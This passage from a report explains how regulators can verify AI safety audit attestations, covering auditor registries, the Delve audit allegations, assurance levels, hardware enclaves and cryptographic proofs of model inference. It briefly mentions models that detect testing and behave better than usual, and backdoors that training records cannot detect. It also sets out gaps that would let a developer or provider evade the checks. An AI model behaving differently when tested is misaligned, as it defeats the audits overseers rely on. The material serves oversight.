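The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, dates them to that day. The Governor of California announced them two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. IVOs would need a licence and would have to give state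 regulators their unredacted findings.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would be able to revoke the licences of IVOs that lost their independence or expertise. The recommendations also ask California to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. State assignment would address that pressure more directly than SB 813's ban on payment by result, under which an auditor that gives a bad result can still lose the next contract.

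None of this is binding unless the legislature passes new laws, and legislators can't propose bills until 7 December. For now, a verifier should treat an attestation that mentions a "licensed" Californian IVO as false.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on *notified bodies*, organisations that a member state has assessed as competent to examine certain products and reported to the European Commission. A notified body must be independent of the companies whose systems it assesses, and it can't have helped to design those systems. The Commission gives each body an identification number and lists it in a public database called NANDO, along with the work it may do. A verifier should check both the body's name and the work it is approved for, because a body may be approved to assess lifts but not AI.

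These bodies have a limited role. Under the AI Act, most providers of "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring or education assess their own compliance. Notified bodies examine AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as medical devices. They also examine some biometric systems, mainly those whose providers haven't fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. The act doesn't require a notified body's certificate for a general-purpose model like Pellan-3. If Pellan presented one for the model as a whole, the regulator should ask what it covered.

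An outsider will be able to look up some individual certificates. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database, and each entry includes the number and expiry date of any notified body's certificate, along with a scanned copy. The regulator could compare the scan with the certificate it received from the company. This is weaker than checking a digital signature, since the provider supplies the scan, but a mismatch would be informative. The public can't see the entries for some police and border-control systems.

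EU law also covers what happens to certificates when a notified body loses its status, a question AB 1405 leaves open. A properly issued certificate can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the system. A verifier therefore has to check both the certificate and the current status of the body that issued it.

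### Accredited certification

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. A certifier audits the organisation and issues a certificate, usually valid for three years, with regular checks during that time. The certificate covers the management system and not a particular model, so Pellan could hold one and still release a model that helps with cyberattacks.

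Anyone can print an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the standards organisation ISO doesn't issue them. Accreditation distinguishes a serious certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including having staff who understand AI. A national accreditation body can examine a certifier against these requirements and then monitor it.

Accreditation bodies also evaluate their foreign peers and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, under an arrangement set up by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). This is called *mutual recognition*. If Pellan's certifier is accredited in the first country, the regulator can follow the chain from the certificate to the certifier, then to the accreditation body and its peers. The regulator should confirm that both the accreditation and the recognition cover AI management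 systems, because a certifier might be accredited only for information security.

People can look up a company or certificate number in the IAF CertSearch database to see whether an accredited certificate is valid. An entry there is better evidence than a PDF from Pellan because certifiers supply the data. If an entry is missing, the regulator should ask the certifier about it before concluding that the certificate is false.

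None of this shows whether Larkfield can competently test a model for cyber misuse. Testing laboratories are accredited under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation under that standard specifically for cyber-misuse testing would be much more relevant to Larkfield's attestation than accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006.

| Status | Look up the auditor? | Look up the individual attestation? | Look up the signing key? |
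|---|---|---|---|
| Californian registration | Yes, once the registry opens | No | No duty to publish it |
| Californian IVO designation | No duty to publish a list | No | No duty to publish it |
| EU notified body | Yes, in NANDO | For some high-risk systems | No |
| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Yes, through its accreditation body | Usually, in IAF CertSearch | No |

### How an impostor could use a real registration number

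Since these registers don't link an auditor to a signing key, an honest firm's status can lend credibility to somebody else's signature. Suppose it is 2029 and Larkfield is a registered Californian auditor:

1. A fraudster copies Larkfield's name and registration number from the registry, or from an advertisement, where the law requires the number to appear.
2. The fraudster sets up another company called Larkfield in a different jurisdiction and gets a genuine certificate for a signing key in that name.
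3. They write a favourable attestation of Pellan-3, add the real Larkfield's number and sign it with their own key.
4. The regulator verifies the signature and the certificate, then looks up the number and finds a registered auditor called Larkfield.

Every check succeeds, but the signature belongs to one company and the registration to another. The registry won't list individual audits, so the regulator can't use it to check whether the real Larkfield ever examined Pellan-3. AB 1405 also doesn't require a report to include the registration number, so a missing number wouldn't prove anything.

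The regulator can detect this fraud by confirming the key and the document with Larkfield, using the address in the registry rather than the one on the attestation. If a registry published each auditor's key, as the EU's trusted lists do for certificate providers, verifiers would not need to contact the auditor.

Californian auditors may not have to wait for a change in the law. The agency must publish the 500-word description that each auditor files, and Larkfield could include the hash of its public key there, since the hash is only 64 characters long in the usual notation. However, auditors have 90 days to report material changes, which is far too long after a key theft. The agency could use its power to adopt regulations to set a shorter deadline for keys. It would also need to make sure that the person filing the key really represents Larkfield, since the act doesn't specify how the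 agency should identify applicants.

### What a Californian registration tells a foreign regulator

If the attestation did come from the registered firm, the regulator in the second country can conclude that Larkfield filed the required information and may legally conduct covered audits in California. It can compare Larkfield's stated procedure with the one the attestation describes. It also knows that Larkfield must stay independent and keep records, and could lose its registration if it neglects these duties.

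The regulator can't conclude that California found Larkfield competent, or that the act covered this audit. If it didn't, the act's rules on reports, independence and records may not have applied. The regulator should look for the signed compliance statement and, if there isn't one, ask Larkfield whether it conducted the audit under the act.

Registration also has no automatic effect under the second country's law. That country might require its own approval, or accept foreign auditors only under an agreement. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets organisations from outside the EU act as notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU. Conversely, an auditor from a third country might be entitled to work there and have no reason to appear in California's registry.

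Access to evidence is the harder problem. Larkfield will have kept its working papers for ten years, but AB 1405 doesn't oblige it to show them to a foreign authority. The regulator could accept the attestation only if Larkfield and Pellan agree in advance to give it access. If the regulator suspects misconduct, one of its officials could submit a report to the Californian agency, since the act doesn't limit reports to residents. The agency "may" investigate but isn't required to.

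### Will different state rules fragment the standards?

Technology companies often object that state AI laws create a patchwork of different rules. An auditor might have to register in several states, and a developer might need several audits of the same model. A Californian registration, for example, doesn't show that an auditor meets the requirements of Illinois SB 315 or any other state's law. A foreign verifier would have to understand each state's scheme before it could interpret signatures made under it.

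Supporters can reply that California's acts mostly borrow existing standards. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and names ISO and the US standards agency NIST as possible sources. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with established auditing standards where practicable, and its provision on earlier audits is meant to reduce duplication. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported both bills, called them "complementary measures".

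This reply works well for registration. Filing the same information in ten states would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't require ten audits. The objection is stronger against the November recommendations, under which the state would set baseline standards and each IVO would turn them into testing procedures. Two IVOs could test the same model against the same Californian standard in different ways, even before another state wrote a standard. Under the recommendations, state standards should refer to national and international ones, which would help if those were detailed enough to determine the tests. Until they are, a verifier should compare the tests that auditors ran, not just the standards named on their attestations.

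## What if the signature is genuine but the audit was not carried out?

A registered auditor with a valid certificate can sign a report on tests it never ran. The signature will verify, a log will issue a receipt for it, and the regulator will find the firm on the register. In March 2026, former customers of Delve, an American startup, alleged that something like this had happened with hundreds of security audits. Delve denies the allegation.

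### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other security audits. In a proper SOC 2 audit, the company being audited describes its systems and lists its security controls. An independent accountant then designs the tests, carries them out and writes the conclusions.

The allegations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an article that a group of customers published under a pseudonym on 19 March. The group had obtained a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, with links to hundreds of draft reports. The article alleges that Delve wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions from a template, and that audit firms willing to go along with this signed them, usually a firm called Accorp for SOC 2.

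Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its systems. One draft, apparently a test of the template, gave the audited company's name as "g" and still included an auditor's report. DeepDelver also compared drafts with finished reports and found that the only change was Accorp's digital signature.

Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, relayed the claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were "nearly identical". But DeepDelver's own count covers only one sentence about security software, which it found in 493 of the files. That sentence is in the audited company's description of itself, where shared wording is less suspicious than in the auditor's findings.

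The 259 type 2 reports, which cover whether controls worked over a period, are more damaging. According to DeepDelver, all 259 had the same tests and conclusions, including the same missing word in a sentence about security incidents. All of them also stated that the auditor couldn't test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 would keep every customer is about one in 700 billion.

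If the files are genuine, this is strong evidence that somebody copied the conclusions. It is weaker evidence that no auditor examined anything, since a careless auditor could have done some work and left the template's wording in place.

### Delve's denial, and what has happened since

Delve replied that it gives auditors access to the evidence and customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final reports. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report." That is compatible with the allegation that Delve wrote reports for others to sign. Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to the business magazine Inc.

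The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve's founders called the article part of a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on 3 April. By then Delve had also lost its place in Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it. Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that Delve promised to drop substandard audit firms and offer free re-audits. Delve's chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which isn't an admission of fraud.

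The AICPA, the US accountants' body that writes the standards for SOC reports, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It may discipline its members and refer unlicensed auditors to state boards. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegations. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions an unconfirmed class action.

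### Running the six checks

Suppose the allegations are true, and one of Delve's customers sends its signed report to a foreign buyer.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pass | The audit firm really signed it |
| Integrity | Pass | Nobody changed it after the firm signed |
| Authority | Apparent pass | It carries the firm's licence number |
| Subject | Partial pass | It names the right company but describes a template |
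| Currency | Pass | The audit period is recent |
| Truth | Fail | The firm did not do the tests it describes |

Checking the firm's authority might even have reassured a buyer. Scape, a Delve customer, pointed out in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that Accorp was "peer-reviewed" through the AICPA. In a peer review, other accountants examine some of a firm's work every three years, so they may never see the report that the buyer is holding. Lema, which sells risk-management software, also points out that a new firm can sell audits before its first review.

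A careful reader would have caught at least one error. DeepDelver found a draft that had the cover of a second audit firm, Accorian, but Accorp's licence number inside.

### Why a false report can go unnoticed

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing the work. Price competition makes this worse. Delve quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor, and added a second certification and a penetration test (a simulated attack). DeepDelver also directly approached a director of another certification firm, who offered both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that pays for less than 20 hours of work, which isn't much for two audits.

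People who rely on audit reports could demand better ones, but many don't read them. DeepDelver reports that quite a few large customers never opened the company's report. Others asked questions and requested the results of a penetration test that had never taken place, and the company lost several deals. The law firm Jackson Lewis, in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, also warns that organisations may accept reports without examining their scope or methods. If most buyers only want to know that a report exists, a company gains little by paying for a thorough one. But IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be held liable.

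An honest auditor can also sign a false report, because the company controls most of the evidence. DeepDelver thinks this happened to Prescient, a more reputable firm that audited the software company Lovable. Prescient's tests seem to have been specific to Lovable, but the evidence included the same board minutes that Delve gave its other customers. Larkfield has a similar problem with Pellan-3, because Pellan operated the machines during the tests and could have connected Larkfield to a safer model.

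### How much deception can the audit withstand?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to show readers how much an auditor depended on the company.

| Level | Access and coverage | Resistance to deception | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system | Low; relies heavily on what the company provides | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
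| AAL-2 | More non-public information; risks across the company | Better; relies less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Higher still; takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test the company's account of itself | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

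How long an audit lasts also affects what a company can hide. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to periodically examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Pellan could tidy its records for a two-week visit. Under continuous monitoring, it would have to keep up the deception every day, and more of its staff would probably have to know.

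Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level along with its scope, conclusions and reasoning. Larkfield's attestation should therefore state "AAL-1" next to the 98% refusal rate. Otherwise the regulator might assume that Larkfield had ruled out a substituted model, when it had only tested the model Pellan provided.

Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research to make the two highest levels feasible and affordable. They want the leading developers to try out AAL-3 methods first and AAL-4 methods later. A government that needs to rule out deception by a foreign developer can't get that assurance today.

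Even AAL-4 would protect the auditor only against a dishonest developer, so a dishonest auditor could still print "AAL-4" on an invented report. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit board. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

### Asking the auditor, and inspecting its work

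Confirming the report directly with Larkfield catches forgeries and impostors. But a firm that signs whatever it receives will also confirm the report, so the regulator should also ask questions that are hard to answer without having done the work, such as who ran the tests and on which days, which harmful requests Pellan-3 answered, and what Larkfield changed between its first draft and the final version.

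The next step is to inspect the working papers, the records an auditor keeps of its tests and evidence. Larkfield's should include all 600 requests and responses, with times and the names of the testers. A conclusion dated before the evidence is a bad sign. If Larkfield timestamps its files as it works, it can't easily fake a convincing history later.

Inspections of financial audits show how often even established firms fall short. PCAOB inspectors read an audit's working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. According to the PCAOB's staff, about 39% of the audits inspected in 2024 had at least one serious deficiency of this kind, down from 46% in 2023. The Journal of Accountancy reports another significant decrease in 2025. These rates don't represent all audits, because inspectors choose some at random but others for their risk. A deficiency also doesn't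 mean that the accounts were wrong, and the decline doesn't prove that inspections improved the work. But without inspections, investors would have known about few of these failures.

A reviewer can also repeat some of the tests. Suppose Larkfield invented a tenth of its 600 results. A random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one invented result, but the reviewer might not recognise it. Pellan-3 refuses nearly all harmful requests, so an invented "refused" would usually match the repeated test. Repeating tests is therefore a better way to check the model than to check whether the auditor carried out the audit. To check the audit, the reviewer needs traces of the original work, such as server logs showing 600 requests from Larkfield between 4 and 29 May. Those logs should come from Ostrow if possible, since Pellan might have helped to invent the results.

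### Comparing reports for copied text

A buyer with one SOC 2 report can't tell that 258 others contain the same conclusions. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA similarly warned peer reviewers in May that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When timelines look unreasonably short or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select about five audits by different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm didn't adapt its work to each client, the audits don't meet professional standards. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

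Five reports are enough to expose a firm that copies everything. If it copies half its reports from one template, a random sample of five has an 81% chance of containing at least two copies. If it copies only a fifth, the chance falls to 26%, so the reviewer should take a larger sample.

Delve is right that shared text can have an innocent explanation. Auditors reuse standard wording for their legal responsibilities, and two audits against the same standard may include the same tests. Identical results, exceptions and mistakes are much harder to explain. Checking for shared text will become less useful as firms learn to avoid it, because a language model can rewrite one invented report in 500 ways. Reviewers would then have to compare the evidence behind the reports.

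DeepDelver could compare Delve's reports only because of a leak. A public log of readable AI audit attestations would let anyone make an initial comparison.

### Liability, and who pays the auditor

Auditors may take more care if people who relied on a false report can sue them, but the outcome of such suits is uncertain. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss claims against KPMG, which audited the parent company of the failed Silicon Valley Bank (*In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that KPMG did anything wrong. In February 2025, a magistrate judge in Delaware recommended dismissing investors' claims against the audit firm BDO, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. A foreign regulator would have a harder time than these investors,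 and a small firm set up to sell signatures may have no money to pay damages.

Professional discipline can be mild. King & Spalding describes a settlement with an accountant whom the AICPA accused of failing to plan an audit properly or gather enough evidence. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the penalties included an admonishment and 21.5 hours of training. The AICPA's *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) would send many complaints about audit work to the firm's current or next peer review instead of an ethics investigation. The AICPA expects this to correct problems faster, but a complaint that arrives just after a review might wait years for the next one.

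Changing who chooses and pays the auditor would address the incentive directly. Compulsory rotation, the mildest version, limits how long an auditor can depend on one client, but the client still picks the replacement, and few firms may be qualified to audit a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

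The clearest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from environmental auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with 473 factories there and published it in 2013. In the treatment group, auditors were assigned at random, earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might repeat their measurements. In the second year, they also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

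The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also depended on measurements that a second person could repeat at the same chimney. For AI audits, a regulator could copy the random assignment and central fund fairly easily, but the repeat checks would require access to the same build of the model the first auditor tested.

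## Can an audit result be tied to the computation that produced it?

Larkfield can invent a test result because a person at Larkfield writes the number in the report. If the machine that ran the test signed the result, nobody at Larkfield or Pellan could change the number without invalidating the signature. This requires either a chip that signs a record of what it ran or a mathematical proof of the computation.

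### How a chip vouches for the code it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that protects the code and data inside it from the machine's operator. It encrypts its memory, so Ostrow's administrators shouldn't be able to read a model or a test running on their own machine. Suppose Larkfield wants to test Pellan-3 in a TEE at Ostrow's data centre:

1. The machine loads the testing program, and the chip hashes the program's code and settings. This hash is called the *measurement*.
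2. The program generates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
3. Larkfield sends a fresh nonce (an unpredictable number).
4. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and the program's public key. It uses a private key of its own that is designed never to leave the chip.
5. Larkfield checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurement with the one it expected.
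6. Larkfield encrypts its test questions with the program's public key, so only the program inside the TEE can read them.

Larkfield can work out the expected measurement by building the program from its published source code. If somebody had changed one line so that the program counted every answer as a refusal, the measurement would be different. The nonce stops Ostrow from replaying an old hardware attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* points out that the evidence also depends on how current the list of approved measurements is, since attackers may have found a flaw in a version approved last year.

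### The three protocols of Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to run safety tests when the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its questions. It has three protocols.

*Preparing the model* is optional. Pellan checks the TEE's hardware attestation, then encrypts its model and sends it to the TEE. The TEE quantises the model, hashes both versions, signs a statement linking the two hashes and returns the quantised copy encrypted. This lets Larkfield test a model whose full version wouldn't fit in the TEE's memory.

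The audit runs in a new TEE. Pellan uploads the model and Larkfield uploads its test code and questions, all encrypted. The TEE runs the model and test code in a sandbox, which further isolates them from the program that hashes and signs. The test code outputs only an overall result, such as "98% refused". The chip signs this result together with the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and the TEE publishes the signed statement in a log and shuts down. This process hides the questions from Pellan and the weights from Larkfield. The drawback is that nobody can read the 12 answers in which Pellan-3 failed to refuse.

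The *Serving users* protocol stops Pellan from passing the audit with one model and selling another. A third TEE fetches the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own hardware attestation, which customers can check before they send anything. The TEE hashes the model that Pellan loads and stops if the hash is wrong. With each reply, the customer gets a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. A customer who received working attack code could show this statement to the regulator as evidence that the audited model wrote the code. The regulator could also use this protocol to check Pellan's API, which gives the regulator no model files to hash.

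The published protocols omit protection against replayed messages and rules for replacing keys, which a real system would need.

### What the prototype cost

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE from Amazon. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on CPU cores, with its weights quantised to 4 bits to save memory. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, the researchers ran the model on the same number of cores without an enclave, and at 16 bits on a GPU.

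| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself had little effect on accuracy. The researchers attribute the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% to the lower precision and a difference in context size. The scoring program also couldn't read the format of some of the quantised model's answers, and the model's accuracy was 57.4% with those excluded.

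In *Attestable Audits*, using processor cores instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by 21.7 (from $0.12 to $2.61), and adding the enclave multiplied it by another 2.2 (to $5.80). The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 21.7. Most of the enclave's added cost came from having to rent a machine with twice as many cores; the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%.

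The cost hardly matters for a test the size of Larkfield's. If 600 answers averaged 200 tokens each, they would cost about $7 instead of 14 cents, but would take 18 hours instead of 10 minutes. Memory is a bigger problem, because a frontier model wouldn't fit.

### TEEs on GPUs

The researchers expected a version using GPUs to cost as little as five times the unprotected price. More recently measured overheads are much lower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared an eight-GPU machine with its protection on and off. Protection reduced the output of well-configured language models by about 1–3%, but by 30–40% with standard software settings, and it slowed training by 10–13%.

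The slowdown comes from communication, since the calculations inside each GPU run at normal speed. Each instruction from the main processor to a GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, this made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single instruction, each step took 1.04 times as long. Traffic between GPUs is also encrypted, which accounts for the slowdown in training.

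Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in this technology. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites figures showing that protection slowed processing on the older H100 GPU by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one.

In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described GPU TEEs as limited to one GPU and said they needed more research before regulators could use them. The tests on eight GPUs, which included a model with 397 billion parameters, show that GPU TEEs are no longer limited to one GPU. But the tests didn't cover traffic between machines, so they don't show that the method works for a training run like Pellan's, on 16,000 chips.

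*PAL*M* (2026) is a research system that uses Intel processors and H100 GPUs to attest to properties of generative models. Large datasets usually sit in storage outside the TEE, and training software reads them in random order. The system uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order, so the result still identifies the whole dataset.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Pellan could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the regulator that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its model's weights. Pellan would first publish a *commitment*, which fixes the weights but doesn't disclose them. It would then attach a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof could check that the committed model produced the reply.

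Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose Pellan claims that table C is the product of tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recalculating C takes a billion multiplications. The regulator can instead wait until Pellan has fixed C, then pick a random column of 1,000 numbers. It multiplies B by the column, multiplies A by the result, and checks that the final column equals C times the random column. This takes three million multiplications.

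Proof systems do their arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. With a prime of about two billion, a wrong C would have at most about a one in two billion chance of passing this check. In a real proof, the regulator doesn't see A or B, and the software derives the random numbers by hashing what Pellan has already committed to.

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described them as impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

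That judgement is already out of date. On 2 November, the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters, although only about 17 billion are active for each token, and it appears to be the largest whose replies anyone has proved. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. A request of 1,024 tokens, the longest FlashProve can handle, gives a proof of about 19 MB that takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

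At these speeds, a proved audit is practical. If each of Larkfield's 600 requests used the full 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove them all in about an hour and a half. The proofs would take up 11 GB, and the regulator could check them in under three hours, but it would need the prompts and replies. If Larkfield wanted to keep its questions secret, it could check the proofs itself and ask the regulator to trust its count. For the regulator to verify Larkfield's count without seeing the questions, someone would have to build a proof that also covered the grading.

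*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that handles requests of up to 16,384 tokens and also proves that the model sampled its output at random, as promised. The system proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

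| | TEE on B200 GPUs | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chip makers | The cryptography and the checking software | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Cost relative to running the model | 1.01–1.03 times, if well configured | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Largest model tested | 397 billion parameters | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Version of the model covered | The one in ordinary use | A whole-number version | A whole-number version |
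| Keeps the weights secret | Yes, unless someone breaks the protection | Yes | No |

The cost figures are only roughly comparable, because each study used a different baseline.

Both systems' reliance on integer versions of models is a serious limitation. Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests processed together, so the systems first convert them to exact integers. Sable's integer version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, FlashProve's developers also checked 192 replies generated in the ordinary way, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every token. A proved audit would therefore apply to the integer version, so Pellan would have to serve that version to customers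 or show separately that the original is equally safe.

Song, an independent researcher, avoids the conversion by proving randomly chosen parts of the ordinary computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply without being caught. The system is meant to catch companies that save money by switching to a cheaper model, and these settings are enough for that. Song explicitly excludes minor tampering with replies, but such tampering matters a lot in a safety audit, because changing the first few words can turn an agreement to help into a refusal. Lowering the share of words that could be replaced undetected from a half to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

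### Attested training records

A test result doesn't show what data Pellan trained its model on. The regulator can't check Pellan's account by training the model again. Apart from the expense, the same code and data can produce different weights each time (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*), so something has to record the training while it happens.

AICert, a demonstration by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to record how a model was trained. A TPM is a security component in most servers that stores hashes of the software a machine loads as it starts. AICert adds the training procedure, the data and the finished weights to this record, and produces a signed bill of materials. Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the record.

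The record identifies the training data, but Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that AICert can't detect poisoned data. They therefore overstate what the record can show when they write that a verifier could use it to confirm that training introduced no backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. The demonstration also covered only fine-tuning on public data, and no third party had audited it. It used virtual TPMs on Microsoft's cloud, so a verifier would have to trust Microsoft as well.

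Zero-knowledge proofs of training exist too, but on a small scale. The largest test in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove the work on 512 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Which providers offer attested inference

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure runs a language model in a TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

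Anthropic has published *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* as research, not as a product. It hasn't announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services, and Ticong reports that the code is labelled as unmaintained. The third protocol in *Attestable Audits* would attach an audit result to a provider's replies, but no provider appears to do this. So a customer can at best learn which model answered, and has to find out separately whether anyone audited it.

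### Trusting the chip, the test and the auditor

A verifier that accepts a hardware attestation relies on the chip maker's design, firmware and signing keys. A thief who stole the maker's key, or a government that forced the maker to misuse it, could produce a valid attestation for a test that never ran. Researchers have also published attacks on this kind of hardware. Some need physical access to the machine, which the operator always has, and in a dispute between states the operator may be the party under suspicion. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

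*Attestable Audits* replies that the parties can repeat each step on several makers' hardware and let each verifier choose which results to believe. Suppose Larkfield uses three makes, and attackers have an independent 5% chance of breaking each one. They would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of deceiving a regulator that insists on all three results, because they would have to break all three makes. But each TEE holds a copy of the weights and the questions, so there is about a 14% chance that at least one leaks them, which Pellan may find unacceptable. The regulator would also have to allow for small random differences between the three results.

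Even perfect hardware would sign the result of a bad test. Suppose Larkfield's code counts any answer containing "sorry" as a refusal. An answer that apologised and then supplied the attack code would count as safe, and the signed figure of 98% would still be what the code computed. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and a regulator agree on the code and questions beforehand, but a foreign regulator that receives the result months later sees only the hashes of the code and questions. It would have to ask Larkfield for the code or trust whoever approved it. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and matching hashes wouldn't reveal this.

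Much of an audit can't run in a TEE. When Larkfield interviews Pellan's staff about whether they feel free to report incidents, there is no program to measure. Larkfield should therefore state in its attestation which results a chip or a proof supports and which rest on its own judgement.

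## How can a developer's compute declaration be checked against other organisations' records?

The regulator can't yet get a signed total for Pellan's training run from the chips. It can instead compare Pellan's compute declaration with other organisations' records, above all Ostrow's usage records.

### Which laws depend on training compute

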